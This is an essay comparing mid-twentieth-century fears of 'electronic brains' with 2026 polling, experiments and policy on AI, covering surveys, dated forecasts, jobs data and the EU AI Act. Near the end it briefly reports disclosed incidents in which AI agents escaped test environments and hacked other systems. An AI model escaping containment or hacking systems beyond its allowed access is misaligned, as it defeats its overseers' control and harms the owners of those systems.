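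Whether a fear led to a law may have depended most on whether there was a workable remedy. Unemployment also had victims and was the subject of hearings, but the licenses that the Triple Revolution committee proposed in 1964 were too vague to enact. In 1973, Sweden's parliament required licenses for computerized registers of people and told the licensing board to refuse any register that would intrude unduly on their privacy. A Swedish inspector could ask whose names were on a tape, which was easier than working out what a calculation was for, as Berkeley's inspectors would have had to do.

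The laws therefore covered only personal records. Sweden's Data Act required a company to get permission to keep a list of its customers on a computer, but it did not regulate programs that learned to play checkers or planned a war unless they stored information about identifiable people.

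## How the early fears compare with public views of AI today

Pollsters now ask Americans about artificial intelligence several times a year, and the answers sound gloomier than the ones Robert Lee described after the 1963 survey. But the large recent surveys don't repeat his questions, so they can't show how much opinion has changed. They are more useful for learning whether people fear the same things.

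### What the new surveys asked

The Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, has asked people six times since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. This is the current wording, from *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then jumped to 52 percent by August 2023 and has stayed near that level. Pew worded the 2021 question a little differently, but the jump came later, in the months after the public release of ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language.

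Another Pew survey, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), covers the speed of AI's progress. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include questions about harm and benefit, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one about human survival. For Europe, Verian's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* summarizes results from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys.

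| Survey | When | Who | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Are you more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23, 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right |
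| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Will AI's impact on the US over ten years be positive or negative? | 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal |
| Gallup | 2026 | US adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
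| Verian | April–May 2024 | EU citizens | Will AI destroy more jobs than it creates? | 66% yes |

Survey wording makes a large difference to the results. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 53 percent said it would. Gallup's 39 percent is lower probably because half of its respondents chose the middle answer, which Quinnipiac doesn't appear to have offered. Different answer choices could easily produce as large a gap between two surveys sixty years apart.

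The closest modern match to the agree-or-disagree statements of 1963 comes from a European survey. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that AI and robots steal people's jobs, according to the EU's open-data site, data.europa.eu. About as many gave the pessimistic answer to the more neutrally worded question in the table, so the loaded word "steal" seems to have had little effect.

Gallup's question about whether AI does particular tasks better or worse than people is the closest to the old question of whether computers can think like a human being. Americans rated AI below people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice. Lee had found unease together with a belief that the machines had no limits, whereas many people today apparently worry about a technology they consider less competent than a person.

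Lee found that people could think computers both useful and unsettling, but Pew's main question hides this mixture because respondents have to weigh one feeling against the other. Someone who is thrilled by AI and slightly more worried gives the same answer as someone who is mildly worried and not excited at all. The European results do show mixed feelings. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), the Eurobarometer report, found that more than six in ten people considered robots and AI good for society, and 84 percent said these technologies needed careful management. At least 44 percent must therefore have held both views.

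The 1963 interviewers don't seem to have asked about human survival. Quinnipiac's pollsters did, and then asked which danger concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The majority was closer to Berkeley, who feared the people controlling the machines, than to Wiener.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other worries

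Some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a catastrophic danger, another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent across groups, the researchers used real headlines and opening sentences that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times.

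Reading the catastrophe items raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests that the items distracted them from those harms. But in the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher among those who had read about catastrophe, a difference that could easily be chance.

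Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A researcher who tests 69 false ideas at the usual 5 percent threshold can expect three or four to look true by luck, so they applied a correction for multiple tests. With the correction, the 0.42-point drop narrowly missed the threshold.

The experiments show how a few headlines affect a reader in one sitting, though years of such headlines might have a larger effect. They do not show what happens inside a ministry or a foundation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the evidence about individuals but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. The 1960s offer one modest example of an institution's response. Representative Gallagher's subcommittee took up computerized records, and Congress dealt with them, even though writers were publishing a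 great deal about minds and machines at the time.

### The argument from past panics

A popular reply to today's worries about AI is that people panicked over electronic brains, nothing happened, and so today's fears are mistaken too. Two versions of this argument appeared on the same day in September 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, grouped the "controlled monster" headlines of the 1940s with other overblown scares, such as "Frankenfoods". Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, cited the post-First World War prediction that the next war would wipe out European civilization.

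One could argue that expert alarm about AI today should not change anyone's mind very much, because experts raised a similar alarm at least once when no disaster was coming. Those worried about thinking machines around 1950 included Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, and William Grey Walter, another pioneer of the field. *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) reports that Walter saw "something sinister" in the new "mechanical monsters". Some of the reasons for alarm then were the ones experts give now, including machines that follow orders too literally and factories that need no workers. Computers went on to spread from a handful of laboratories to nearly every office without mass unemployment or a machine revolt.

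That is a reasonable argument about how much weight to give an alarm. Suppose ten new technologies appear and one of them is really dangerous. If experts sound the alarm about all ten, the alarm tells us nothing, and the chance that any one of them is dangerous stays at 1 in 10. If they sound it about the dangerous one and only three of the others, the chance rises to 1 in 4 for each technology with an alarm. A record of false alarms can bring the estimate back down to 1 in 10, but the defender needs an argument about the technology itself to bring it any lower.

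The record is also biased toward warnings that proved wrong. The Freethink article on Wiener, which says his prophecies "didn't come true", came from the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects past hysteria and moral panics. Warnings that turned out to be right don't belong in such a collection. At least one warning from the electronic-brain years, about government data banks, was right. Christopher Pyle revealed the Army's files on civilians less than four years after Gallagher's hearings.

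The claim that people panicked is doubtful. The alarming British quotations are real, but nobody has counted them. The American headlines of 1946 were mostly admiring, and Lee found only an undercurrent of unease.

### Wrong, or early by decades

Several forecasts from the period had dates attached, so it is possible to check them.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1946: questioning a machine will be as easy as questioning a person, possibly in 30 years | 1976 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
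| Wiener, 1949: a crisis over jobs in ten to twenty years | 1959–1969 | No crisis; US unemployment averaged 3.8% in 1966 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | 1967 | Certainly by May 2026 |
| Burck, 1964: computers will mass-produce popular tunes in twenty years or so | 1984 | Late "by at least a factor of three", according to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) |

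The forecasts about what machines would do came true decades late. Wiener's forecast of harm failed, because the crisis he expected within twenty years had not happened by 1969. His admirers can say that he was also early, but anyone whose prediction fails can say the same. The defense is weak unless they can identify something that was missing in 1969 and is present now.

Wiener also warned about fast machines with badly chosen purposes. The years that passed without serious harm from such machines did not test this warning, because no learning machine controlled anything important.

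Confident reassurance has the same problem. The OUPblog essay that quoted the British headlines dates from a few years before ChatGPT. It relied on Turing's 1952 opinion that it would be at least 100 years before a computer passed his test, stated that there was "no reason to doubt his predictions", and concluded that the time to plan for utopia or dystopia was far off. Whether today's chatbots pass the test depends on how strict the interrogator is, but half of American adults now hold typed conversations with them, and a quarter of the 100 years remains. In 2015 Proudfoot complained that commentators usually overstated AI's progress, which may have been true then but was out of date within a decade.

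### Whether one case predicts another

People who know the history draw opposite lessons from it. The Conversation's *We've been here before* compares the Navy's 1958 promises for the perceptron with current claims about AI, and describes the field as going through booms and busts while its supporters forget why earlier efforts failed. The argument is about hype, but it also applies to fear, since a machine that lacks the promised abilities can't do what its critics fear.

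A. Michael Noll, who worked at Bell Laboratories in the 1960s, thinks the claims made for AI today are the same ones he heard then. His essay *The Soul of the Machine*, published in April 2026, calls the new systems "just faster and more powerful machines with more complex programs". Noll saw the earlier period firsthand, but speed and complexity were what worried Wiener. Noll also recalls proposing in 1961 that a person supervise every ultimate decision made by a self-changing program, and he now wonders how the program could verify that its supervisor was human. The problem's long history offers little reassurance if it is still unsolved.

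The historical argument against the analogy is that AI stopped regularly falling short of expectations. A history of the field in Communications of the ACM describes decades of disappointing projects, followed by a "sharp contrast" in the 2010s, when machine-learning tools exceeded expectations in one use after another. A forecaster who discounted every claim about AI because of the perceptron and machine translation would have predicted well until about 2010, but poorly since.

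The earlier episode shows that expert fear and falling unemployment can coexist for a generation, but a single case can't settle the matter because it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Whether the remedies of the time worked

A warning can also look foolish afterward because people acted on it. This explanation fits the fear of data banks best, since Congress refused to pay for the national center and later gave people rights over their federal records.

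It fits jobs less well. Wiener wanted a Council of Labor and Science to study what was coming, but nobody convened it, according to Ghosts of DC. The article says Washington "moved on" after the 1955 hearings, which overlooks the 1962 retraining act. But retraining helps people fill vacancies and doesn't create them. The fall in unemployment after 1961 had more to do with the tax cut and war spending. Employers' promises not to lay anyone off protected only people who already had jobs.

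The explanation doesn't fit the fear of machines in control. No machine took over because the machines weren't capable of it. Safeguards can't be the reason, since nobody set up Berkeley's inspectors or anything like them.

### What machines can now do

Paul Armer, in his essay on attitudes toward intelligent machines, quoted a critic who would not grant that machines could think until one proved Fermat's last theorem. Nobody had proved the theorem in the early 1960s, so every living mathematician would also have failed the critic's test. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

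In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which software verifies every logical step. The company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so Armer's critic could still have said that the machine discovered nothing.

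He would have had more trouble with a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, the year of ENIAC's debut. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a one-unit square make four such pairs, and squeezing the square into a diamond until its short diagonal is also one unit long makes five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified its proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

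These results undercut Samuel's 1964 reassurance that a machine would always need an instructor who understood more than it did. Anthropic reports that people gave only occasional broad instructions on the Fermat project, such as which part to prioritize. No one could have shown OpenAI's model the answer, because no one knew it.

Proving theorems doesn't endanger anyone, and a system's skill at mathematics is a poor guide to what it would do if it controlled something important. But people who say that today's fears repeat those of 1950 have to account for the difference between machines that prove theorems and one that played an "advanced novice" game of chess. People also expect more of machines now. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked that the Fermat proof "hardly caused a stir".

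### Jobs

The evidence on AI and employment in 2026 resembles what the Labor Department found in 1960, when office jobs disappeared with hardly any layoffs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) did not find a general loss of work, but it found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In both periods, the people who lost most were probably those whom employers didn't hire.

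Other studies find smaller effects. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but that total employment in the exposed occupations had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests that a weak job market explains part of the decline.

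Public expectations are far gloomier than any of these findings. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows the sharpest rise among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent. The American evidence of harm is strongest for this group, so their worry may reflect their own and their friends' experiences looking for work.

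But young adults worry less about their own jobs. In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 29 percent of adults under 30 feared that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49. An older worker with a mortgage has more to lose, and a young person who can't find a first job has no job to worry about.

Europeans had become slightly less worried about AI's effect on jobs by 2024, when 66 percent expected it to destroy more jobs than it creates, down from 72 percent five years earlier, according to Euronews (2025). But a later Eurobarometer survey found growing concern about AI in general, according to Digital Watch's *Child safety concerns dominate Europe's digital agenda*.

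### What the makers say

IBM's salesmen told nervous customers that a computer was only a quick moron, but the leaders of several AI companies now warn about the technology they are building. In May 2023 some of them joined leading scientists in signing a statement, which Hoes and Gilardi quote, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by the fall of 2026 leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

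The public seems to believe the warnings about AI without trusting the people who give them. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders. These views are consistent, since people can believe a leader's warning about a danger without trusting that leader to manage it. "Terrified" is the headline writer's word, and people can accept that something could happen without being frightened of it.

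The Cold War argument about foreign competition has survived almost unchanged. Armer and the CIA's translation experts used Soviet competition to argue for more research, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain. The public appears less persuaded by this argument than officials are. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

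### Law

The early laws on computers covered personal records but not thinking machines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, which people can apply to many different tasks, and to restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026).

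Berkeley's inspectors would have had to judge calculations, but the Commission can test a model's abilities. Testing is probably easier, although it can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

Strong public fear does not explain very well where these powers came from. In a fall 2024 survey summarized by Verian, only 35 percent of EU citizens expected AI to affect daily life badly over the next 20 years, while 55 percent expected good effects. Americans gave much more negative answers in 2026, though to different questions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. As with jobs in the 1960s, wide agreement on the need for action has not been enough to bring it about.

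### Daily use

Almost nobody in 1946 had used a computer, and Lee found less unease among people who worked with one. Americans, however, have not become less concerned about AI as more of them have used it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, and that 24 percent used them every day. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 51 percent in August 2024 and 52 percent in June 2026.

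Within a single survey, however, heavy users of AI were less pessimistic than non-users about its overall effect. In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. As in Lee's survey, part of this gap may exist because people who dislike the technology avoid it. The two groups barely differed on jobs and privacy. Fifty-eight percent of non-users and 57 percent of heavy users expected a bad effect on jobs, and 68 percent and 69 percent expected a bad effect on privacy. Using a chatbot may make the technology less strange, but it doesn't give people a reason to think their jobs are safe.

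### Publicity or danger

Some writers think fear of AI comes mostly from how people talk about it. Historian Charles Yood, in work described by Penn State, suggests that the metaphor of the mechanical brain helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the field's name was a marketing term from the start, and argues that scientists who speak of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, goes further, saying that people in the industry put out scare stories whenever attention drifts, because the stories attract investment.

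Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support the milder claim, since a few headlines changed what people thought AI could do. Pitcher's claim is harder to defend, because IBM had a strong incentive to know what attracted money, and it judged that frightened customers were bad for business. Today's companies depend more on investors, who may react differently. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern.

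The other view is that people worry because the danger is real. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues against dismissing the risk of an AI catastrophe as hypothetical. As the title suggests, the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Few people would board a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

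Experts' priorities only partly overlap with the public's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8 percent, followed by the concentration of power, with 23.5 percent. The public's greater fear of human misuse fits that order fairly well, but the experts disagree too much to provide a firm standard for judging whether the public is right.

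The jump in Pew's figures between December 2022 and August 2023 doesn't show which of the two views is right, because a far more capable product and the statement about extinction arrived in the same few months. The middle of 2026 is a slightly better test. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good got nearly the same answers in September as in March, despite the warnings about rogue agents in between. The warnings should have changed opinion if publicity alone drove it, and the incidents should have changed it if people were following the danger closely. Most people may already have made up their minds.

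In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people opposed to new data centers in their own areas rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. Data centers are the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over the same period. Like Gallagher in 1966, the people against data centers had a particular project to oppose, and many of them may have been thinking of their electricity bills.
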